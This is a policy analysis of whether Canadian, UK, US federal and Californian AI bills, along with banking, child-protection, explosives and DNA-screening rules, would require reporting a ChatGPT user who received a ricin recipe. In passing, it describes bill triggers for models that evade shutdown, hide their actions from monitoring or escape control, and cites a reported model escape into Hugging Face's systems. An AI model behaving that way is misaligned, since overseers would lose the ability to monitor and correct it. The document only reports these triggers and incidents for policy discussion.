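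Bill C-34 was still awaiting its second reading debate on 23 October, according to Griffin (2026) in *‘Waiting too long’*. By 5 December it was before the House of Commons heritage committee, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year. The blogger howardalaw (2026), in *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, reports that the minister in charge, Marc Miller, said he was open to amendments. The blogger doubts that Miller meant it, and the government has the majority to vote down any it dislikes. The arguments the post describes are mostly about age limits and hate speech, so there is little sign that the committee will change "should notify" to "must notify".

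Even if the bill passes early in 2027, the guidelines will not come soon. The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) reports that the new regulator should take 18 months to set up after the bill becomes law, so it would not be ready before the second half of 2028.

Bill C-34 is not yet law, so it did not apply to the ricin case. If it had been in force and the user had lived in Canada, a plain statement about killing their parents would have required ChatGPT to break off the conversation. That should have kept the user from receiving the recipe if the statement came first, but it would have been too late if the statement came afterwards. OpenAI would have had official advice on whether to notify the RCMP, but could still have chosen not to.

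### The United Kingdom

The UK's Online Safety Act covers search services, pornography sites and services where users share content with one another. Ofcom, the regulator, said in 2024 that the Act covers some chatbots, such as those that search several websites or let users share chatbots they have made. ChatGPT's search function could bring at least part of the service under the Act.

The Act mainly requires companies to assess and reduce the risk of users encountering illegal content. It also requires them to report child sexual exploitation and abuse to the National Crime Agency, but not threats to kill or bioweapon queries. In February 2026 the government announced plans to extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. That could force companies to prevent more dangerous answers, but the plan did not cover reporting users.

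An older law, the Terrorism Act 2000, comes closer to requiring a report. Anyone who has information that they know or believe might help prevent an act of terrorism must disclose it as soon as reasonably practicable. The maximum sentence for staying silent is ten years in prison. The duty could apply to a reviewer who reads an extremist's plan to release a pathogen. It doesn't cover every dangerous question, because the reviewer must know or believe the information might help prevent terrorism, which the law limits to acts meant to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause.

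The ricin user talked about killing relatives, and the coverage mentions no political, religious, racial or ideological cause. Neither the Online Safety Act nor the Terrorism Act would have required OpenAI to report the user, even if the user and the relatives all lived in Britain. OpenAI could still have called the police, since UK data protection law lets companies share personal data to prevent a crime.

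## What the proposed American laws would make reportable

Members of the US Congress have introduced several bills that would give the government more information about dangerous AI, but almost all of that information would be about models. None of the federal bills clearly requires a company to tell the police about someone like the ricin user. California's PAUSE Act deals more directly with people who tell a chatbot they want to hurt others, but it lets the company decide whether to notify anyone.

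The AI Incident Reporting Act is the federal bill most relevant to the Journal's findings. Unlike California's SB 53, it would require developers to report a model that could help people make biological weapons, even if nobody had been harmed.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, introduced the bill (H.R. 9477) on 25 June 2026, a month before the Journal's article. His office and Mark Beall, who runs an advocacy group called the AI Policy Network, both support the bill with arguments for reporting incidents rather than users. Moran's office argues in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the government has had no formal way to learn when something goes wrong with an advanced model. Beall says the government needs "a reliable window into powerful AI models developing dangerous capabilities".

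#### Who would report, and when

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write rules designating the models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The bill itself lists no models and sets no computing-power threshold. In setting the thresholds, the Secretary would have to give particular weight to whether a model has the capabilities that the bill makes reportable. OpenAI and Anthropic already treat their leading models as possible sources of help with biological weapons, so the rules would almost certainly cover them.

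A company that substantially modifies a covered model can also count as a developer, but one that only hosts somebody else's open-weight model can't. This is odd because the host, not the developer, can read users' conversations.

Developers would have seven days to report once they know, or reasonably believe, that a reportable event has occurred. The Secretary would have to require faster reports of anything that presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. Seven days is soon enough for a regulator who wants to study a model's weaknesses but far too slow to stop a poisoning. The faster deadline would help only if the poisoning counted as reportable.

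The bill doesn't require companies to monitor conversations, so a company that monitored them less would have less to report, as with the federal duty to report child abuse material.

#### The weapons trigger

Four of the bill's seven triggers have little to do with bioweapon queries. They cover a model's attempts to escape human control, the theft of model weights, cyberattack capabilities, and the ability to speed up AI research. The other three cover weapons, near misses, and anything else the Secretary adds by regulation.

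The weapons trigger applies to model capabilities that could materially help people develop, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The model must help people who would otherwise lack the ability to do so, and the scale, speed or sophistication involved must be enough to pose serious risks to national security or public safety.

All of these conditions describe the model. If a biosecurity researcher and a would-be murderer each got the same recipe from ChatGPT, the weapons trigger would apply equally to both conversations, because both reveal the same capability. The murderer's stated intention might worry whoever read the report, but it wouldn't be why OpenAI had to file it.

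Once OpenAI had reported that a model could guide novices through making a toxin, it might not have to report the next hundred people who received such guidance, because they would be using the same capability and the bill requires follow-up reports only when "additional material information" becomes available. The hundreds of users in the Journal's article could therefore have led to only one report.

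That report might have been due before most of them had typed a query. A company that had internally flagged a model as high-risk, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-5, would struggle to deny that it reasonably believed the model had a reportable capability. When OpenAI later lowered the rating, it might have had to explain the change to the Commerce Department in a follow-up report.

The trigger covers poisons less clearly than epidemics. The bill doesn't define "public safety", and OpenAI could argue that a plan to kill two parents endangers a family, not the public. The better answer is that the trigger concerns the model's capability, and a chatbot that explains ricin to one angry relative may explain it to many others. OpenAI could also argue that the recipe is in books. The bill has no express exception for publicly available information, but a model provides little uplift if it only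 repeats what is in library books.

#### The near-miss trigger

Moran's bill would also require developers to report some near misses, which SB 53 mostly doesn't. They would have to report cases where a serious incident was reasonably likely and only luck prevented it. The bill's examples of luck include the actions of a third party and "the absence of capability or intent on the part of a user".

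That last example closely fits the Journal's article. If ChatGPT gave a curious student workable instructions for a dangerous pathogen, nobody died because the student didn't want to kill anyone, not because of anything OpenAI did. A regulator would want to know about such an incident.

The harm must have been "reasonably likely", though, and a lawyer could argue that it never was if the user had no wish to cause it. Moran presumably means that the same answer could easily have reached somebody dangerous. Commerce would probably have to clarify this in its guidelines, or companies would use the narrower reading to justify reporting very little.

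The trigger also excludes harm that the developer's own safeguards prevented. This is reasonable because ChatGPT refuses a great many requests, and reporting every refusal would overwhelm the Commerce Department with cases where the model worked properly. But a user who announced a plan to poison their family and was refused help five times would probably not trigger a report, even though the police would have more reason to visit that user than the student.

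OpenAI could also argue that suspending a user is one of its safeguards, and that the suspension, not luck, prevented the harm. That is plausible for somebody who needed months of help with a virus, but much less so for the ricin user, who had already received a detailed answer.

The table applies both triggers to four situations. The second and fourth are hypothetical, because the coverage doesn't establish who received usable answers about viruses.

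| Situation | Weapons trigger | Near-miss trigger |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT gives a detailed ricin recipe to a user who talks of killing their parents | Possibly, if the recipe provides real uplift and endangers public safety | Possibly, if the user never acted |
| ChatGPT gives a curious student expert instructions for altering a virus | Probably | Probably, unless Commerce reads "reasonably likely" narrowly |
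| ChatGPT refuses a user who plainly intends to poison someone | No | No |
| A tester gets expert pathogen instructions from a model before its release | Probably | Not needed, since the capability is already reportable |

#### The user's name

A report under the bill could still identify a user. It must include "any known or suspected threat actor", where applicable and as far as the developer knows, along with any safeguard that failed. The bill doesn't define "threat actor", a term that security specialists use for the person or group behind an attack. The term would seem to cover a user who asked for ricin and talked of murder, but not a student who asked out of curiosity.

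This is the closest any of the federal bills comes to requiring a report on a user, but the name would go to the Commerce Department, which has no officers to send to the parents' house. The Secretary could share the report with law enforcement and intelligence agencies but wouldn't have to. In the ricin case, the police would have learned of the threat only if OpenAI had judged the recipe reportable, treated the user as a threat actor and told Commerce, and the department had then passed the report on.

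The bill also doesn't amend the Stored Communications Act. If that Act covers chatbots, a company might argue that it can't give the government a user's messages or account details outside an emergency. Congress could settle the question by adding an exception.

The last trigger would let the Secretary add any capability, incident or "combination of circumstances" related to serious harm to national security or public safety. A determined Secretary might use this power to make companies report credible threats by users, whether or not the model helped. Companies would probably challenge such a rule in court, since every other trigger in the bill concerns models or their theft. It would be safer for Congress to write the duty into the bill.

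#### Notice to Congress, protection and penalties

If a report described an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, the Secretary would have 48 hours to inform the party leaders in both chambers and the chairs of six committees. The Secretary would have 30 days to pass on follow-up reports. The bill gives no deadline for an ordinary first report, perhaps by oversight.

The public would learn much less. Freedom-of-information laws would not apply to the reports, and the bill doesn't require a published summary. Journalists would still need sources inside the companies to learn about cases like the July accounts.

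Developers would get legal protection in return for reporting. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate or punish that company, except to enforce the reporting duty. They could still use it to prevent harm, and a court could find the company liable based on evidence from other sources.

This protection partly addresses the concern of Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, that a referral can reveal how a chatbot helped a dangerous user. Under Moran's bill, the report itself couldn't be used against the company. But the transcript existed before the report, so victims suing OpenAI could still demand it.

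The protection doesn't extend to users, so a prosecutor who received a report from Commerce could apparently use it against the person named in it. If Commerce read "threat actor" broadly, some harmless people would end up in government files, while the company that had given them the dangerous answer would have immunity.

A developer that failed to report could face a fine of up to $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. The Secretary of Commerce could also demand records and testimony to check whether a company had complied. This power might prove more important than the fine. Had the law been in force, Commerce could have required OpenAI to explain how it had judged the hundreds of suspended accounts.

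### Two voluntary schemes

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, introduced S. 5061, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), on 21 July 2026. It defines an incident much more broadly than Moran's bill does, as any event that materially increases the risk of an AI system endangering human life, health, property or the environment. Endangering one person's life is enough, so a chatbot giving a ricin recipe to someone who talked of murder could easily qualify.

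But reporting would be voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, would set up a way for companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academic researchers to share information. It would publish suitable incidents in a database, anonymising the people affected unless they agreed to be named. A testing organisation such as SecureBio could submit its findings even if the developer preferred not to report them, but NIST would have to consult the developer before publishing a safety incident.

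Warner's bill has a compulsory part, which would require developers of the most advanced models to give the National Security Agency access to a model at least 21 days before its release. The agency might find that the model explains toxins too freely, but there would be no ordinary users to report because the public would not yet have used it.

H.R. 9333 would also set up a voluntary reporting scheme through NIST. In June, Deborah Ross, a Democrat from North Carolina, offered a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026). Under it, people could report "flaws" that allow a system to break a safety policy, and NIST would oversee a national database. OpenAI forbids help with bioweapons, so ChatGPT's ricin answer would count as a flaw. The definition doesn't depend on malicious intent or resulting harm, so the remark about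 the parents would make no difference.

Voluntary schemes can work for flaws that companies want help fixing, but they work poorly when a company has already chosen not to tell the authorities.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) with Moran on 23 July 2026. Its main purpose is to ensure that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would also require an incident report to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 15 days after a company became aware of one of these events:

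- a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a model hides its capabilities, intentions or actions from monitoring
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend
- a model's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage

A poison recipe could fall under the last item if OpenAI had not intended ChatGPT to provide it and enough people died. A court would also have to accept that the chatbot's conduct, and not only the poisoner's, caused the deaths. The ricin user's plan involved two people, so OpenAI would have had nothing to report even if the user had carried it out.

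The bill mentions individual users in one place, where it would require companies to have the technical ability to suspend any user whom they or the Secretary identified as posing a risk of a covered incident or of breaking the law. OpenAI can already suspend users. The bill would not require companies to tell the government which users they had identified.

### The FRONTIER Act and two newer proposals

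Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the only one of these federal bills that would expressly require reports to the police. A developer that discovered a critical safety incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. It would have 72 hours to report other critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department.

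The July text defines critical safety incidents and catastrophic risks much as California's SB 53 does. It is somewhat broader, because theft of a model's weights or loss of control over it would count even if nobody was hurt. But misuse by a user would count only after it had caused harm, and only if the risk was catastrophic. The bill would therefore not cover the ricin user or a measles project that the police still had time to stop.

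The July text would also let members of the public report critical safety incidents confidentially. An employee who disagreed with a company's decision not to report could use this channel, but only for incidents on the same narrow list.

Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and an independent auditor would check their compliance each year. If OpenAI's framework included a promise to refer certain biological queries, the promise would be binding, as it would be under SB 53. Breaking it could cost OpenAI up to $1 million a day, and the annual audit would make a breach easier to discover.

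Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared the new version with two other proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The article describes no duty to report users in any of them.

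Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. A regulator might refuse approval to a model that answered too many dangerous biology questions. This would address the worst part of the ricin case, the recipe, but wouldn't help police find someone who had asked for one.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Evaluators at OpenAI might come across alarming conversations, though their job would be to assess models. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The ricin user's parents are third parties, but the poisoning would have been their child's action, so the rule probably would not apply.

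### Where the federal bills stand

The table shows what each bill would produce. "None described" means that Transformer's comparison mentions no such report.

| Bill | User report | Incident report | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | No separate duty, but reports must include any known or suspected threat actor | Required | Introduced in the House, 25 June 2026 |
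| Secure AI Development Act (S. 5061) | No | Voluntary | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee, July 2026 |
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9333) | No | Voluntary | Replacement text offered, June 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | No | Required | Introduced in the House, 23 July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July text | No | Required | Pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, September 2026, and since revised |
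| MONITOR Act | None described | None described | Proposed, not law on 4 December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | None described | None described | Discussion draft on 4 December 2026 |

PolicySoup's *Improve the tracking and processing of security and safety incidents and risks* (2026) and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) record the committee stages of S. 5061 and H.R. 9925. The outlook in September was not encouraging for any of the bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive, with President Trump still opposed to regulation.

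The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed both chambers by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again. As of 5 December, all of these bills are likely to lapse, unless Congress attaches parts of them to a larger bill in its final weeks.

All five numbered bills predate the Journal's article, so it can't have prompted them. Their sponsors had other incidents in mind. Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), cited the escape of OpenAI's model into Hugging Face's systems and the hacking abilities of two Anthropic models. Trahan also cited the Hugging Face incident and warned that it might be the first of several escalating accidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Neither statement mentions people who ask chatbots for poisons.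 It is unclear whether any member of Congress has cited the Journal's findings since.

The bills rely on incident reports because their sponsors are concerned about events like a model breaking into another company's computers, for which such reports are the natural remedy.

### California's PAUSE Act

Gail Pellerin, a Democratic member of California's State Assembly, took a different approach in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1988* (2026), the PAUSE Act. The name stands for "Preventing AI User Self Endangerment", and the bill is mainly about suicide, but its protections would also apply when a user threatened somebody else.

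*AB 1988* (2026), an analysis of the bill for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the trigger as a "credible crisis expression", a statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. Companies would have to judge statements in context rather than just search for keywords. The danger need not be imminent, and a desire without a plan would be enough, so the trigger is considerably broader than OpenAI's referral threshold.

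The PAUSE Act would apply to anyone who offers a companion chatbot in California. According to the committee's analysis, general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also be companion chatbots. California's existing companion chatbot law applies only to platforms offering several chatbots, according to the same analysis, but the bill has no such limit. The California Broadband & Video Association opposed the bill because it considered the definition of a companion chatbot too broad.

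#### What the company would have to do

The company would have to run a system that detects these statements. After the first one, the chatbot would warn the user, encourage them to seek human support and give the number of a suicide and crisis line. If the user made a second one within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop responding until a human moderator had read the statements in context, decided what to do and written down why.

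The moderator could end the pause, suspend the account or notify "any appropriate contacts or authorities". The company would choose among these according to its own published policy. It would also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on its use of pauses, without identifying any users. The bill would therefore require neither reports on individual users nor incident reports in the usual sense.

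Its monitoring requirement may be the most valuable. A system built to detect threats against others would have been more likely than OpenAI's biological checks to catch the ricin user's remark about killing family. None of the federal bills described here would require companies to look for such remarks.

The two-step design would have limited the benefit. The coverage describes one remark by the ricin user. On that evidence, ChatGPT would have displayed a warning and a crisis line, and the conversation could then have continued. The pause and human review would have begun only if the user had made another threat within three days. Canada's Bill C-34 is stricter on this point because it would require the chatbot to break off the conversation after the first expression of intent.

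The design makes sense for suicide, because a sudden silence might leave a distressed person feeling abandoned. It makes less sense for a threat to kill someone, because a crisis line might calm a distressed user but would not warn the intended victims.

The PAUSE Act would also have left OpenAI free not to call the police in the Tumbler Ridge case. Van Rootselaar might well have triggered a pause, but people at OpenAI reviewed her account even without the law. The Act would have required the company to record its reasons for not calling at the time, and that record would have been useful to the police, the courts and the families afterwards.

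People injured because a company broke the rules could sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater. If a company skipped a required pause and the user then poisoned someone, a surviving victim might have a claim over the missing pause, but not over the company's failure to call the police.

#### The bill's fate

The Assembly passed the bill in the spring of 2026. CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026) records that it reached the Senate on 21 May and went to the Rules Committee, which assigns bills to other committees. California's two-year legislative session ended on 31 August, so the bill died unless the Senate passed it by then. It is unclear whether the Senate did.

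Even if it became law, the PAUSE Act would not make most of the queries in the Journal's article reportable. Someone who asked only how to spread a pathogen through the air, and never mentioned wanting to hurt anyone, would not have made a credible crisis expression. OpenAI could answer or refuse the question and suspend the account without telling the authorities.

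## Reporting duties in banking, child protection and the sale of dangerous materials

American banks must report customers they suspect of crimes, and online services must report child sexual abuse material. In the European Union, sellers must report suspicious purchases of explosives precursors, the chemicals people use to make homemade bombs. Makers of synthetic DNA will soon have to report certain orders if they want to keep selling to researchers funded by the US government. Several people who want chatbot companies to report dangerous users have cited duties like these as models.

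The table compares the four systems. "None described" means the summary of the DNA policy by the security organisation NTI mentions no such rule.

| | Banks (US) | Child abuse material (US) | Explosives precursors (EU) | Synthetic DNA (US policy of November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reason to suspect a crime, in a transaction of $5,000 or more | Actual knowledge of apparent abuse material | Reasonable grounds to suspect that a buyer wants to make explosives | A flagged order or an unresolved concern about one |
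| Deadline | 30 days, or 60 if there is no suspect | As soon as reasonably possible | 24 hours | A federal standards agency will set one |
| Recipient | FinCEN, part of the Treasury | NCMEC, a nonprofit clearing house | A national contact point | Federal authorities such as the FBI |
| Legal protection for the reporter | Broad | Broad, with exceptions for misconduct | None in the EU regulation | None described |
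| Secrecy towards the customer | Required | No express ban on telling the user | No express rule | None described |
| Penalty | Fines, and prosecution in serious cases | Up to $850,000 for a large provider's first failure | Each country sets its own | Loss of federal funding |

### Suspicious activity reports by banks

Under the federal rule in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a bank must file a suspicious activity report, even without proof of a crime, if it has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or that the customer is trying to hide where it came from. It must also report a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for the customer, if it has looked for a reasonable explanation and found none.

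Banks send the report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The thirty-day deadline would be far too long for a planned poisoning, but banks must also phone the police immediately about anything urgent, such as ongoing money laundering. The bank must keep its supporting documents for five years, and no one who works there may tell the customer about the report.

Banks also have to look for suspicious activity. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for federal bank examiners, describes a process much like OpenAI's. Software or an employee raises an alert, staff investigate it, and someone decides whether to file a report. But outsiders also check the bank's work. Managers must be able to explain how they set their filters, someone independent must test the software, and examiners read a sample of the bank's decisions. No American regulator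 reviews OpenAI's referrals in this way.

According to the examiners' manual, a bank can't catch everything, and customers can't successfully sue a bank for reporting them, even if the report was voluntary and the sum was below the threshold. Banks therefore risk much more by missing a serious case than by reporting a doubtful one. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records over $1.3 billion in civil penalties that year, almost all of it from TD Bank.

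### How much use the bank reports are

Banks and other financial businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Investigators use these reports. According to FinCEN, a bank or other business had already reported the main suspect in some way in 88.6% of the cases that criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened in fiscal 2025.

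Far fewer IRS investigations began with a report. FinCEN puts the share at 11.7%, and about one investigation in ten began with a suspicious activity report. There is no figure for how many FBI cases began with a bank report, only for how many had some link to one. Such links were most common in organised drug crime, at 47.6% of active investigations, and least common in international terrorism, at 15.1%. Terrorist attacks often cost little, so bank records may contain few signs of them.

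Bank reports seem to be much better at adding to what the police already know than at starting investigations. This distinction matters for chatbots. In the ricin case, a report would have had to start an investigation, because the police apparently had no other reason to look at the user. In Tumbler Ridge, the local police already knew Van Rootselaar, and a report could have added to what they had.

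In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, Anthony (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates that bank reports led to only about 275 IRS investigations in 2025. His main argument against the whole system is that if the reports mostly help once the police have a suspect, the police could get a warrant for the records instead. He recalls a former FinCEN director asking what the FBI did with the data and hearing that it was a good place to check a suspect's name and address.

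His figure of 275 is an estimate based on earlier years' caseloads, and it covers one agency, while 464 can search FinCEN's database. Most of the 28.7 million reports in his title are for cash transactions above $10,000, which banks must report whether or not they suspect anything.

The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed 19 large banks, which reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of the reports. The institute lobbies for banks, which would like to file fewer reports, and its 4% figure excludes cases where officers read a report in the database without contacting the bank. The figure therefore probably understates how often investigators use the reports, though perhaps not how often a report changes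 what they do.

There are few better figures because the government has not collected them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that law enforcement gave FinCEN only limited data on how it used the reports, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022). A law passed the year before the audit required FinCEN to tell banks, where practicable, which of their reports had proved useful, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *Compliance, exemptions, and summons authority*. After half a century of bank reporting, nobody can say with much confidence how many crimes it has stopped. A chatbot reporting law could avoid this problem by requiring the police to record, from the start, what they do with each report.

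#### What happens without judgement

The cash reports show the risk of rules that leave no room for judgement. Financial institutions filed roughly 167 million of them in ten years, according to GAO. Law enforcement opened about 5.4% of them in FinCEN's database, according to regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). A law that made companies report every question about ricin would be similarly easy to follow and enforce, but most of the reports would probably go unread.

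Raising the dollar thresholds would reduce reports that depend on suspicion much less than cash reports. According to a FinCEN analysis cited by GAO, doubling the thresholds would have cut the number of cash reports banks filed in 2018 by 65% and the number of suspicious activity reports by 21%.

Each suspicious activity report also takes about 21 hours on average, according to a Bank Policy Institute figure in Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*, while the official estimate is about two. Regulators have begun to respond to complaints about this workload, so anyone who copies the banks' system now would be copying one that the government is trying to slim down. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes proposed rules under which the Federal Reserve and other agencies would focus more on "significant or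 systemic" failures and less on technical ones.

### Reports to the child protection clearing house

NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Part of the fall came from a change that let companies combine reports about the same viral material.

Researchers at Stanford University, including Pfefferkorn, studied the system in 2024 and found that police struggled to tell urgent reports from the rest. Many reports contained too little information to act on. The researchers cited estimates that roughly 5% to 8% of reports led to an arrest in the United States.

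Reports are thin partly because Congress left most of their details to the company's discretion. Van Dort overstates the requirement in writing that a report must include the complete communication, along with whatever identifies the person and the account's location. A company can comply with the law by filing a report that gives an investigator almost no useful information. A law on chatbot threats would need to specify what a report must include, since a ricin question without the remark about killing family would look like thousands of others.

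The clearing house is worth copying because it sends many reports abroad. Without a similar body, OpenAI would have to find the right police force for each user it reported, whatever country they were in.

The comparison with child abuse reporting is weaker on detection. Companies find much of the abuse material by matching files against lists of known images, and a match is strong evidence in itself, but no such list could exist for an intention to poison someone.

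### Suspicious purchases of explosives precursors

EU rules in force since February 2021 ban the general public from buying the most dangerous explosives precursors without a licence. They also require sellers, including online marketplaces, to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours, whether or not the sale goes through. Each country runs a contact point that takes reports day and night. Sellers give the customer's identity, if possible, and their reasons for suspicion.

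The EU regulation gives examples of what should make a seller suspicious. The customer may seem unfamiliar with the chemical's normal use, want an odd quantity or combination, refuse to show identification, or insist on an unusual way of paying. Sellers must have reasonable procedures for noticing these signs, but they don't have to investigate the customer.

Reports like these can work. In 2015, under earlier EU rules, shop staff near Frankfurt alerted the police to a couple who had bought an unusual amount of a chemical that bomb-makers use. The police found a pipe bomb at the couple's home. A court convicted the husband of weapons and explosives offences, but it wasn't convinced that he had planned an attack, despite the purchase, the use of a false name and the bomb.

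One success is weak evidence of how well the whole system works. EU countries send the European Commission a yearly count of reports, but the count can't show how many of the reported customers were dangerous and how many were harmless buyers such as gardeners.

These rules are a closer parallel to chatbot reporting than the banks' rules are, because a seller's suspicion often comes from a conversation. A conversation with a chatbot can also reveal that somebody can't explain why they want a toxin. But the shop in the Frankfurt case had a sale to report, which gave the police something physical to look for. The EU's list also covers ingredients for explosives, so these rules wouldn't have required anyone to report the ricin user for buying castor beans.

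### Suspicious orders of synthetic DNA

Laboratories order synthetic DNA online by sending a supplier the sequence they want. Suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is.

Screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids was voluntary in the United States for two decades. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Private companies then developed screening software, and the government later issued advice. The health department's guidance, which ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* explains to suppliers, still consists of recommendations.

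Voluntary screening has left large gaps. In a test published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's knowledge, and 36 shipped them. A supplier cannot report an order it fails to recognise as dangerous. No public yearly count of reported DNA orders exists to compare with FinCEN's.

#### What changed in November 2026

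On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new policy on buying synthetic DNA. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. It must also screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA, using software or services that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The operators of those screening systems will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

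The policy takes full effect in October 2027. NIST still has to set the timetable and procedure for reports, and its work depends on funding. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal money immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university. These penalties put most of the pressure on buyers. A supplier that ignored the policy would presumably lose its certification and those customers.

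As of December 2026, no federal statute generally requires DNA suppliers to screen orders or report suspicious ones. The new policy is a condition of government funding, and a later president can change it. A company that sells only to private laboratories can still skip both screening and reporting. The Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* notes that California has some requirements for its public universities.

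Scientists have mostly welcomed the US policy on synthetic DNA as a start. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays reactions collected by *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the policy will make misuse harder, but he also thinks that some key terms are vague and that a determined buyer could still find ways around the rules. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy covers new benchtop machines but not the many older ones that laboratories already own.

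The policy also applies only in the United States. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, looks at parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the EU and New Zealand. She suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening anyway, to keep access to American customers. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a target of having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030. The target suggests that their organisation, Sentinel Bio, which works on preventing pandemics, thinks screening is far from universal today.

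Sentinel Bio also wants rules and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that a criminal can't easily tell which supplier would let an order through. Critics of OpenAI, however, want a public referral threshold. Outsiders could use a detailed threshold to judge the company's decisions, but a careful user could also learn from it what to leave out of a conversation.

### What the AI company heads asked of Congress

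In June 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for a law requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders and keep records. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a conservative-leaning think tank, organised their open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), with the nonpartisan Institute for Progress. The signatories include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as well as executives of DNA companies such as Twist Bioscience.

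The signatories asked Congress to make suppliers screen orders, verify customers and keep records, so that investigators could trace any threat that screening missed. They did not ask it to make suppliers report suspicious orders to the authorities. They wrote that the evidence on how much AI adds to the present danger is "genuinely mixed", but that more capable models could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept people from biological weapons.

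*AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had introduced a bill in February that would make suppliers screen both orders and customers. The letter urged Congress to act that session. By November, NTI hoped that the next Congress, which begins in January 2027, would early on pass a law that combined the Senate and House bills and covered every supplier.

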